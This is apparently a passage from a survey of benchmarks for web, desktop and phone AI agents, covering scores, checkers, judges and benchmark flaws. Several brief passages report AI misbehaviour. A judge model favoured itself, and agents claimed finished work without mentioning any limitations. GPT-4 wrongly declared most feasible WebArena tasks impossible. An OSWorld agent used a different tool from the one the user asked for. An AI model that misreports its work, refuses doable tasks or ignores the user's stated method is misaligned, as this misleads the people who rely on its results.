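| Judge | Agent using GPT-4V | Agent using GPT-4o | Agent using Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 64.1% | 55.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% |

Each judge gave itself the highest score. The two OpenAI models each scored themselves only one or two points above the other, but Claude 3 Opus gave itself a clear lead that did not appear in either of the other judges' scores.

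WebVoyager scores soon became a popular way to advertise agents. *WEBSIGHT* (Bhathal and Gupta, 2025) lists published scores of 73.1% for Agent-E, 85.8% for Skyvern 2.0 and 89.1% for Browser Use. These aren't strictly comparable, because some developers tested on the full set of tasks and others left out outdated ones. Bhathal and Gupta tested their own agent on only 50 tasks. By April 2026, Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager* listed a GPT-5 agent at 90.6% and MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model, at 78.2%.

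### Questions that need the whole web

Unlike WebVoyager, *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) doesn't specify which site the agent should use. Its 214 tasks include web searches that had recently taken people at least several minutes, variations on these written by crowdworkers, and tasks from professionals in fields such as biology and law. The answers are spread over 258 websites. One task is to find which Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes and available on Netflix in the US has the highest IMDb rating.

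Every task has a fixed answer, so a program can do the scoring. Text earns credit for overlapping words, and a number earns

score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller)),

where "larger" and "smaller" are the agent's number and the correct one in order of size. This is generous. If a daycare centre charges $1,000 and the agent answers $2,000, it gets 0.70.

SeeAct scored 4.1% and left 84% of the tasks unanswered. Yoran and colleagues extended it with a plan, a memory for facts found along the way, and actions for searching and going back. This agent, SPA, scored 11.1%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% without web access, mainly because it answered 90% of the tasks while SPA answered 36%. SPA was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo on the tasks it answered.

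The best results, 25.2% with GPT-4 Turbo and 26.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from systems that used the model's guess from memory when SPA gave no answer. The GPT-4 Turbo system got only 9.9% of answers exactly right, so most of its score was partial credit. AssistantBench remained hard for some newer models. *Browser Use*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists o4-mini at 24% and DeepSeek V3 at 2%.

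### Online-Mind2Web

In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents were as good as their WebVoyager scores suggested. They wrote a deliberately simple agent that makes one Google search, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without using the site any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so these tasks required hardly any of the skills the benchmark was meant to test.

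Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Most come from Mind2Web or a later live version of it, and 75 are new. The tasks include finding shared student rooms in Melbourne with a private bathroom, estimating income tax and making a frog meme. Tasks that took a person up to five steps count as easy (83 tasks), six to ten as medium (143), and eleven or more as hard (74). The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample, including about half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

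Xue and colleagues tested six agents, starting each on the right website and instructing it not to use Google. At least two people graded every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Claimed on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, human grading | Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge | Agreement of WebJudge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.1% | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
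| Browser Use | 89.1% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | close to 90% | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |

With 300 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 30% by about five points either way, so the first four agents are effectively tied. SeeAct, whose design was more than a year old, did as well as agents that developers had presented as major advances. (It now ran on GPT-4o, as did Agent-E and Browser Use.)

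Operator and Claude 3.7 did clearly better, but they could also take more steps. The three agents on GPT-4o were limited to 25 steps and Claude 3.7 to 50, while Operator's attempts often ran to more than 100 screenshots. On tasks it completed successfully, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

Operator used some of those steps to correct itself. In one attempt, it tried to filter men's blazers by black, clicked blue by mistake, noticed the error and fixed it. In a test on recorded sessions, the click on blue would have counted as a wrong step, and Operator would have had no chance to correct it. Operator's most common failures involved filters and sorting, such as searching for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user had asked for 2004 to 2012.

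WebVoyager's easier tasks explain part of the drop from its scores, and its lenient grading probably explains more. Its judge reads the agent's final answer, which may be false. In one Online-Mind2Web attempt, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as being near Kentwood, Michigan. When Xue and colleagues ran this judge with GPT-4o on five of the agents they tested, it agreed with people only 74% of the time, compared with the 85.3% that He and colleagues had measured on their own agent. The scores can't show how much each cause contributed, because Xue and colleagues took the WebVoyager scores from the developers instead of regrading those attempts.

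### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues also built a more careful judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its explicit requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only those with at least a 3 go forward.
3. It reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

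Selecting images in the second step keeps evidence from the middle of a long attempt without giving the model too many images. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final answer, which is still a sensible precaution with much better agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) found that in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points on browser-based office tasks, agents had reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

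With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time on average. High agreement is easier to reach for some agents than for others. A judge that marked every attempt a failure would agree with people on 69% of SeeAct's attempts, because SeeAct usually failed. For Operator, giving every attempt the same verdict would match people at most 61% of the time, so WebJudge's 83.7% agreement is more impressive there. WebJudge-7B, a cheaper version that uses a small trained model for the screenshots, reached 87.0% agreement.

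Most of WebJudge's mistakes were successful attempts that it marked as failures. With o4-mini, it gave all six agents a lower success rate than human graders did. Xue and colleagues also ran it on 1,302 attempts from five other benchmarks. It was right about 82% of the attempts it passed, but it passed only 48% of those that had actually succeeded.

Some of this strictness comes from its instructions. If a user asks for the cheapest product, the agent must use the site's sort function unless every available item is already on the page. Typing all the requirements into the search box counts as a failure, because the site may return products that don't meet them. These rules guard against lucky guesses, but they bring back some of Mind2Web's problem, since an agent can fail for taking an unapproved route to the right product.

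### Changing sites and blocked agents

The live websites that benchmarks use change over time, which researchers call drift. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web about two years after its release. They found that 47% had become invalid or had a recorded route that no longer worked.

Changes to live websites can lower scores in two ways. If a site removes a feature that a task needs, no agent can complete the task, so even a perfect agent scores only 90% when 10% of tasks are broken. If the right answer changes, an agent that finds it is marked wrong because the stored answer is out of date. Yoran and colleagues chose questions whose answers seemed stable, but judged that 41% of them could change after a year or more.

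Maintainers can keep a benchmark usable by removing or replacing broken tasks. Xue and colleagues promised replacements of similar difficulty for Online-Mind2Web. After such changes, however, scores from different years come from slightly different tests.

Many sites also try to block automated visitors, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise do. Whether a site blocks an agent can depend on the browser and network, so a site may block one of two equally capable agents and admit the other. Operator, for instance, ran in a remote browser provided by OpenAI, while the Claude agents used a local one.

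Live benchmarks usually leave out sites that are likely to block agents. He et al. excluded sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA, and Xue et al. excluded sites with strong bot protection. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how agents perform on the excluded sites. Researchers also avoid real purchases and changes to accounts, so live benchmarks mostly test finding and filtering information. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely book a flight or manage someone's account.

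Even the sites that remain may work more reliably during a test than they usually do. *WAREX* added network faults, unexpected pop-ups and other site problems to three existing benchmarks, including WebVoyager, and success rates fell significantly.

### Online-Mind2Web in 2026

Newer models alone did not immediately close the gap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 runs on Online-Mind2Web with 12 models and two web-browsing scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, with a listed cost of $171. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 came second, at 40.0%, with a listed cost of $1,577. Princeton's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, warned in October 2026 that some of its listed costs were exactly double the true figure. Even if only the Claude run's cost was doubled, that run still cost more than four times as much as the GPT-5 run.

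Agents from companies such as Hark, Yutori and Google did much better. OSU NLP's official *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* ranks human-graded and automatically graded results separately. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* shows a ranking from the benchmark's team that uses human grading as its main measure. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* collects scores from several developers.

| Agent | Human grading | WebJudge | Source of the score |
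|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | – | Ranking shown by Careerflow |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | – | Ranking shown by Careerflow |
| Yutori Navigator n1 (November 2025) | 78.7% | 64.7% | Yutori |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | Yutori |
| Enhans ACT-2 with GPT-5.4 | 57.3% | – | Ranking shown by Careerflow |

Steel.dev ranks another agent, Browser Use Cloud, first at 97.0% but names no checker beside the figure. It also lists the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser at 71.0%, a figure OpenAI reported without publishing the underlying runs.

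For both agents scored by WebJudge and by humans, the WebJudge score is about a sixth lower. A judge that rejects a fixed share of real successes lowers a good agent's score by more points than a poor agent's, so the choice of judge matters more as agents improve. Someone who compared Navigator n1's WebJudge score with Gemini's human score would rank the two agents in the wrong order.

The top human-graded scores correspond to 293 and 292 of the 300 tasks. Drift had therefore made at most seven tasks impossible when Hark's agent ran, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading agents. Artificial Analysis says other public browser benchmarks are also near saturation for frontier models.

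## How well did agents do on working copies of real websites?

An agent can buy, post and delete freely on a self-hosted copy of a website, but not on a live one. WebArena, released in 2023, became the standard benchmark built on such copies. The best agent in its first tests completed about one task in seven, while people completed nearly four in five.

### WebArena's sites and tasks

To decide what to copy, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose the four most common kinds of site. They built each one from open-source software:

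- a shop with about 90,000 products
- a forum in the style of Reddit, with 95 sections and 127,390 posts
- a copy of GitLab, where programmers share code, with 300 projects
- the administration pages of an online store

Agents can also use a map of the north-eastern United States, a copy of Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a notepad. They start each task logged in as a particular user. They are a customer with more than 35 past orders in the shop, and the owner, who can change everything, in the store's administration pages.

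The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill. In one template, the agent has to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, so each pair of sites gives a new task. Some tasks involve several sites. To plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums, for example, the agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, work out a route on the map and write it into a GitLab project.

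### One task and its checker

WebArena's checkers look at the text of the agent's answer, the address of a page, or the state of a page or database.

| Check | Example task | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
| Address | Open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to me | The address of GitLab's list for that user |
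| Page or database state | Post to ask whether I need a car in NYC | A new post with the right words in the right forum |

For the last task, an agent might open the list of forums, choose "nyc", start a new post, type the question, submit it and declare the task finished. The checker then works as follows:

1. It finds the address of the user's latest post.
2. It opens that page and extracts the text of the post.
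3. It passes the attempt if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC".

An agent that reached the forum through the search box would also pass. But the wording still matters. "Is a car necessary in New York?" fails, although it asks the same thing as "Do I need a car in NYC?", which passes.

GPT-4 judges the answers to 82 tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39.

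### GPT-4 and the impossible tasks

The agents could take up to 30 steps and saw each page as an accessibility tree. In one version of the prompt, Zhou and colleagues told the model to stop if it believed that a task was impossible. GPT-4 then declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Its overall score was higher without this hint:

| | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
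| GPT-4 with the hint | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| GPT-4 without the hint | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |
| People | 78.24% | 77.30% | 100% |

These rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible. Without the hint, GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks but correctly identified 12 fewer impossible ones. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 4.4%, close to the 5.05% scored by the weakest model tested, Google's text-bison-001.

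GPT-4 was also inconsistent on similar tasks. It solved every version of only four of the 61 task templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. Some versions are harder than others. For example, copying one named project on GitLab takes much less work than copying all of Facebook's.

In other failures, GPT-4 used the first relevant information it found. Asked to find the best-selling product of 2022, it took the answer from a list of recent best-sellers on the store's front page instead of generating the yearly report. In another task, it repeatedly typed "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words until it ran out of steps. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training on dialogue had taught the model to respond to what was immediately visible, with little exploration.

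### What images add

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has 910 tasks that require looking at pictures, since a text description of a page may not mention, for example, that a shirt is green. It reuses WebArena's shop and forum and adds a classified ads site with 65,955 listings. In a quarter of the tasks, the instruction includes an image, such as a photo of a man with a request to add something like what he is wearing to a wish list. To check the result of that task, a second model is given the chosen product's picture and answers two questions, whether it is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

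| What GPT-4 received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 7.25% |
| Tree with a caption for each image | 12.75% |
| Tree, captions and screenshot | 15.05% |
| Captions and screenshot with numbered marks | 16.37% |
| People | 88.70% |

More than half of the improvement came from the captions, which a much smaller model wrote. With the numbered marks, GPT-4 completed only 12 more tasks. The marks raised its success rate on the forum from 12.38% to 17.14%, perhaps because the forum has many small pictures close together, but made little difference in the shop. Google's Gemini Pro did slightly worse with the marks, scoring 5.71% instead of 6.04%.

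The seven college students who did the tasks mostly made small mistakes, such as putting an item in the basket instead of on the wish list. Some gave up on finding a particular picture after five or ten minutes. When looking for the cheapest product in the shop, they often stopped before checking every candidate. Koh and colleagues expected that strong agents could eventually beat people on such searches.

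### Why business software was harder to read

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for IT support, staff administration and other office work. It covered 33 kinds of task, such as ordering a laptop or sorting a list of incidents. The instructions give every value the agent needs, so the main difficulty is operating the pages.

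Even without scripts and styling, a page's code ran to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens. The researchers gave the models the shorter accessibility tree, but still had to cut off its end when it exceeded a model's limit. The pages also nest documents inside other documents and use ServiceNow's non-standard code, so what a model has learned from ordinary websites may not help much. Forms can change while the agent is filling them in. For example, setting an incident to "Resolved" makes the "Resolution notes" field compulsory. Other fields are behind tabs or have to be filled by choosing from suggestions that appear during typing.

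GPT-4o's results varied greatly by type of task:

| Task | GPT-4o, text only | GPT-4o with marked screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in the company's articles | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Order from a catalogue | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| Read a chart | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Use a menu | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Fill in a form | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Sort a list | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Filter a list | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tasks | 42.7% | 41.8% |

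No model ever filtered a list successfully. The filter is hidden in a menu and needs up to five conditions, each with its own boxes. Some of the failures on longer tasks may come from the test's step limit, since agents had only 15 steps with one action each and some forms have up to 26 fields. Drouin and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks might need more steps.

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) joined such tasks into 341 longer workflows and raised the limit to 50 steps. Each workflow has two versions. In the explicit version of one workflow, the agent has to open the list of expenses, filter it by description and delete the duplicates. In the other version, the agent is told only to complete a task, and has to read a ticket on the screen, look up the company's expense rules in an article, and apply them.

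GPT-4o succeeded on 3.0% of the explicit versions and none of the ticket versions. People succeeded on 93.9% of a sample of both, although most had hardly used ServiceNow before and had only half an hour of training.

A drop of roughly this size is expected when an agent has to complete every part of a workflow. If a workflow has four parts and GPT-4o completes each independently 42.7% of the time, it finishes 3.3% of workflows. But the parts weren't equally hard, and GPT-4o probably couldn't complete any workflow that included a filter. Boisvert and colleagues also saw failures that don't show up on short tasks. Agents tried to click nonexistent buttons that would have finished the job at once, believed they had made progress when nothing had changed, and tried to edit the ticket instead of doing the work it described.

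### WebArena scores from 2023 to 2026

Drouin and colleagues' GPT-4o agent scored 23.5% on WebArena in 2024. They had chosen its settings using other benchmarks, so this was a fair test of a general agent.

The best-known jump came in January 2025, when OpenAI's *computer using Agent* reported a score of 58.1% for CUA, the model behind Operator. CUA looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI also tested it on desktop tasks. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), it had no special commands for moving between pages. In OpenAI's comparison, the previous records were 36.2% for a general computer-use agent and 57.1% for a browser-only agent. CUA's main achievement was therefore to match the browser-only agent while using a general interface.

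| Date | Agent | WebArena score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 with simple prompts | 14.4% | General model |
| 2024 | GPT-4o in Drouin and colleagues' scaffold | 23.5% | General model and scaffold |
| By January 2025 | Previous best computer-use agent | 36.2% | General interface |
| By January 2025 | Previous best browser agent | 57.1% | Specialised in browsing |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's CUA | 58.1% | General model with tips for each site |

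OpenAI's test setup gave CUA tips for each of the benchmark's sites, which *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces. One tip explains where to find past orders, and another states which order status counts as "out of delivery". Without such tips, CUA would have had to work these things out itself, so 58.1% probably overstates how well it would have done on an unfamiliar shop.

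Other developers prepared their systems much more thoroughly. *ActionEngine* (2026) maps the sites in advance with a crawler, then practises on one task from each WebArena template and corrects its map before the test, which uses different tasks from the same templates. This is a sensible way to automate a site that a company uses every day, but the test result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new site. Hand-written policies, tree search and, in WebRL, reinforcement learning also raised WebArena scores.

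Later scores were not always higher. In March 2026, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) reported a score of 38.41% for a general agent that chose one action at a time. The same year, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena Verified, a release with corrected tasks and checks.

Flawed tasks limit scores on the original benchmark. Miyai and colleagues reviewed 229 tasks outside the map site that three models had all failed, and found that 134 had unclear instructions, wrong reference answers or unreliable checks. In one, an agent had to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. It bought a product with a perfect rating but was marked wrong, because the reference answer was that the site could not sort by rating. Such tasks make up about a fifth of the benchmark without the map, so even an excellent agent would score only around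 80% on that portion. The map site has also been faulty since April 2025.

Scores on WebArena-Lite come from a different test than scores on the full WebArena. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) created WebArena-Lite by selecting 165 WebArena tasks, repairing 30 of them and leaving out tasks that involve several sites.

### Chores that need memory

Miyai and colleagues wrote 532 longer tasks for WebArena's shop, forum, GitLab copy and store administration pages. Typical tasks include adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum and counting how often a user posted in each forum over the last 600 submissions. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena in their preliminary tests, but at most 6.8% on the new tasks. Task selection explains some of the drop, because the researchers tested early ideas on a Claude agent and made the tasks harder where it did well enough.

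They ran each model in two scaffolds. BrowserGym is the general one from WorkArena, while AgentOccam was designed for WebArena.

| | BrowserGym | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.1% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 45.1% |

People scored 50.2%, and they failed mainly because they miscounted or missed part of the instructions. They attempted only 117 tasks, one per template, which is too few to tell their score apart from GPT-5's best result. GPT-5 did better than people on the store's administration pages (61.4% to 46.7%) and worse on tasks that involved several sites (35.4% to 57.1%).

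The last three models in the table scored about the same on the original WebArena. Their scores differed more on the chores because finding the right page was no longer the main problem. On the shopping site, GPT-4o reached the required page in 81.1% of tasks but completed only 4.3%, while GPT-5 reached it in 83.2% and completed 43.6%.

GPT-5 rarely got the arithmetic wrong. It more often lost count of items, answered before looking at every page, or failed to sort a list by date. Offering it a notepad didn't help, because it used the notepad in only 12 of 169 memory tasks. On a sample of tasks that required remembering many items, raising its reasoning setting from low to the default increased its success rate from 5.6% to 44.4%.

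Miyai and colleagues also tested the models on 70 chores on live websites. The models ranked in the same order, but GPT-5 completed only 31.4% of the chores. That figure is harder to interpret because live sites change their content and block agents.

### Twenty new sites in 2026

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to WebArena with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, including email, accounting, design and flight search. It restores every application before each task, whereas WebArena's sites keep an agent's changes unless testers reset them. It includes 79 tasks that depend on audio or video.

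The best agents in their November 2026 test were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Both completed 62.3% of tasks within 50 steps. They are general coding agents that had a browser tool but no preparation for particular sites. Their score isn't directly comparable with CUA's 58.1%, because the researchers had discarded every candidate task that an AI agent solved on its first attempt.

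Agents still did worse on tasks that involved several applications, such as summarising a support ticket in a separate notes program. Codex completed 52.1% of these tasks, compared with 67.2% of those within one application. Claude Code completed 55.2% and 65.7%, respectively.

The scaffold mattered at least as much. On tasks without audio or video, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 26.2% of the time in a BrowserGym agent and 47.5% in OpenCode, a coding agent. Kerboua and colleagues caution that the scaffolds differ in tools and in how much text the model can process, so the comparison can't show which feature caused the gap.

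## How well did agents do on desktops and phones?

Besides using web pages, desktop and phone agents have to change system settings, move files and carry information between programs, some of which provide poor descriptions of their buttons or none at all. The two best-known benchmarks for this work, AndroidWorld and OSWorld, appeared in 2024. In the first tests, the best agents completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld's phone tasks and 12.24% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, while people completed 80.0% and 72.36%. By November 2026, agents had passed the human score on both.

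### Learning to use a touchscreen

Phone research began with the more basic problem of getting an agent to touch the screen usefully. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) connected reinforcement learning agents to an emulated Android phone. Each action is a screen position plus one of three commands: touch, lift, or repeat the last action. Android recognises only certain sequences of these as gestures. For example, a touch followed by a lift is a tap, and a line of touches is a scroll. Random actions therefore rarely produce a meaningful gesture.

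The phone also keeps running while the agent decides what to do. If the agent takes too long between touching the screen and lifting off, the phone registers a long press instead of a tap.

The platform had over 100 tasks in about 30 apps, many of them games. Toyama and colleagues tried six standard learning algorithms on a handful of these tasks. Almost all the algorithms learned a simple catching game with frequent rewards, but none did anything useful in Blockinger, a fast game with rare rewards and more complicated controls. The agents saw only a small image of the screen and learned each game from its rewards, so they couldn't have followed a request such as "set an alarm for seven".

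### 715,142 recorded phone sessions

In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) used AndroidEnv to record people following written instructions. The dataset has 715,142 recordings of 30,378 instructions, across at least 357 apps and websites. It is less varied than those totals suggest, because 625,542 of the recordings cover just 306 instructions for Google's apps, an average of about 2,000 recordings per instruction.

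As in Mind2Web, a program scores an agent by comparing each of its actions with the recorded one. A tap matches if its distance from the recorded tap is at most 14% of the screen, or if both land on the same detected element. A scroll matches if it is along the same axis, so an agent that scrolls up instead of down still gets credit. But an agent loses credit for pressing the phone's back button if the person used the app's back arrow, even though both usually do the same thing.

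An agent trained by behaviour cloning matched 73.1% of steps on average, and 59.7% on apps and websites left out of its training data. Google's language model PaLM 2, prompted with five examples, matched 39.6%. The comparison was unfair because PaLM 2 could tap only on text and icons that other software had detected. A third of its test recordings included a tap somewhere else, so it could not have matched every step in them.

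People who judged a sample of the cloned agent's attempts counted more complete successes than the automatic scoring showed, so Rawles and colleagues treat the automatic score for whole tasks as a lower bound.

### How AndroidWorld works

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, replaced recordings with a working phone that testers can reset. The benchmark has 116 tasks in 20 real apps, such as texting a contact, logging expenses and editing notes. Each task is a template, and a program fills in new values for every run, as in MiniWoB. One template asks for a calendar event with a given date, time, title, description and length. A run goes like this:

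1. A random seed picks the values, which might produce a 30-minute event called "Dentist" on 20 October at 14:00.
2. A setup program resets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 and prepares the calendar's data.
3. The agent receives a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and it taps, swipes and types. Its step budget is usually twice the number of steps a person needed.
4. The checker searches the calendar app's database for an event with exactly those details.

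Many Android apps store their data in the same kind of database, so the researchers could reuse much of the checking code. A database check also keeps working if an app's appearance changes. When the stored data isn't enough, for example to tell whether a timer shows the right time, the checker reads the screen. Some two-part tasks, such as turning on Wi-Fi and opening an app, give half credit for each part.

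The researchers' own agent, M3A, chose an action, compared the screen before and after it, and wrote a short note on whether the action had worked. These notes were its memory of earlier steps.

| Agent | Model | What it received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Accessibility tree | 30.6% |
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and marked screenshot | 25.4% |
| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tree and marked screenshot | 22.8% |
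| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Accessibility tree | 19.4% |
| M3A without notes or usage tips | GPT-4 Turbo | Accessibility tree | 19.8% |
| SeeAct, adapted from the web | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and marked screenshot | 15.5% |
| People | – | Screen | 80.0% |

SeeAct had done well on live websites, but it struggled with swipes and long presses. It also kept a history of its actions but not their results, so it sometimes scrolled until it ran out of steps. M3A also had trouble with tasks that required memory, such as copying text from one app to another. It was also slow, taking 3.9 minutes per task with screenshots and 2.5 without.

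The random values affected the results considerably. With three different seeds, the best version of M3A scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. When some tasks were repeated 20 times each, the agent never added an expense or edited a note successfully with one fixed set of values, but it succeeded fairly often when the values changed. On a benchmark with fixed instructions, the agent would have appeared unable to do these tasks.

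### AndroidWorld in 2026

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% on 9 November 2026, each from a single run. Their own system, Minitap, divides the work among five language-model agents. In their tests on three new seeds, it completed 98.0% of tasks on average. It completed every task at least once and 94.0% of them all three times.

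Minitap could take up to 400 steps per task, far more than the original budget usually allowed. Its developers had also improved it on other seeds of the same 116 tasks, and the wording of the request triggers a few of those improvements. The result therefore shows that Minitap can handle new names and dates in familiar tasks, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the benchmark's templates vary the values in a request but do not systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps.

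Performance on real phones can be much worse. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a small model that scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on tasks in a mostly Chinese app environment on physical devices. UI-Venus 1.5, a rival model of similar size, fell from 77.6% to 9.7%. HyMobileAgent's developers built the new test, which may have favoured their model, but UI-Venus's drop still shows how poorly AndroidWorld scores can predict performance in that environment.

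AndroidWorld scores are also an imperfect guide to how well an agent recovers from mistakes. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) restored the phone to its state just after an agent's first error and let other agents take over. FinalRun, a scaffold running Gemini Flash 3.0, completed 68.3% of tasks from a clean start but only 39.1% after an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer tasks from a clean start, 61.5%, but still completed 58.3% after an error.

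In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks through a command line, with little need for the phone's screen. *HyMobileAgent* lists the same model at 56.0% in its comparison of agents that work through the graphical interface. The two tests had different setups, but the gap suggests that an agent can score well on AndroidWorld without being especially good at operating a phone by touch.

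Researchers have since moved to harder phone benchmarks, but scores on these are approaching the maximum too. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks across several apps, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.1% within 50 steps. The best earlier specialised model in its comparison scored 43.9%.

### OSWorld and its checkers

OSWorld applied the same idea to the desktop, but with hand-written tasks instead of templates. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu Linux and use programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird email program and the GIMP image editor. Xie and colleagues took many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and video tips. They wrote most of the 101 multi-program tasks themselves because they found too few examples online.

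Each task has a configuration file that specifies the virtual machine snapshot, the files to download, the programs to open, and the checker. After the agent stops, the software may save an open document so that the checker can inspect it. For a request to delete Amazon's cookies, the checker reads the browser's stored data and checks whether they are gone. For a spreadsheet, it may compare the agent's file with a correct copy.

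Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks, including about two hours on each checker, and wrote 134 different checking functions.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature that the program doesn't have. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore have scored 8.1%, which is more than any agent achieved from screenshots alone in the first tests.

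| What the agent received | GPT-4 or GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 12.24% | 11.36% | 4.81% | not tested |
| Screenshot | 5.26% | 5.03% | 5.40% | 2.42% |
| Screenshot and tree | 12.17% | 11.21% | 5.10% | 4.41% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | 11.77% | 4.59% | 7.79% | 6.72% |

An older Gemini model had the best result from screenshots alone, at 5.80%. The tree helped the GPT-4 models so much partly because it lists every element's position, so a model can copy the coordinates instead of estimating them. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found that more than 75% included inaccurate clicks.

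People completed 71% to 75% of the tasks in every kind of program. GPT-4 with the tree completed about a quarter of the tasks in browsing, email and media programs, but only 3.6% of those in office programs. Agents did better when they could type commands. For one task, the agent used a command-line tool to remove the subtitles from a video and save them as a separate file, as it had been asked to do. But it also used a command-line tool to shorten a video when the user had asked for GIMP.

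The successes were fragile. Xie and colleagues chose 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did well, with a success rate of about half. That rate fell by more than 60% when they moved the window, shrank it or covered the screen with other programs.

*Windows Agent Arena* tested agents on Windows, a more widely used operating system. It has 154 tasks, about two-thirds of them adapted from OSWorld. The best version of its agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% for people. Running many virtual machines at once in the cloud cut the time for a full test from as much as a day to about 20 minutes.

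### The first products and the repair of OSWorld

Anthropic introduced computer use for its Claude models in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with CUA in January 2025. Both companies used OSWorld to measure progress, but scores from different testers were becoming hard to compare. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that leads OSWorld, testers had little reason to report faulty tasks, and some changed tasks to get higher scores.

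On 28 July 2025, the group released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. About ten people had spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems, such as these:

- **Changed websites:** A speed-testing site had removed the download button that one task needed. Other sites had started to block automated visitors.
- **Unclear requests:** An agent asked for a purple background might reasonably choose light or dark purple. The repaired checkers accept a range of colours.
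- **Overlooked solutions:** The original team had marked a change to the background of a code editor as impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it.
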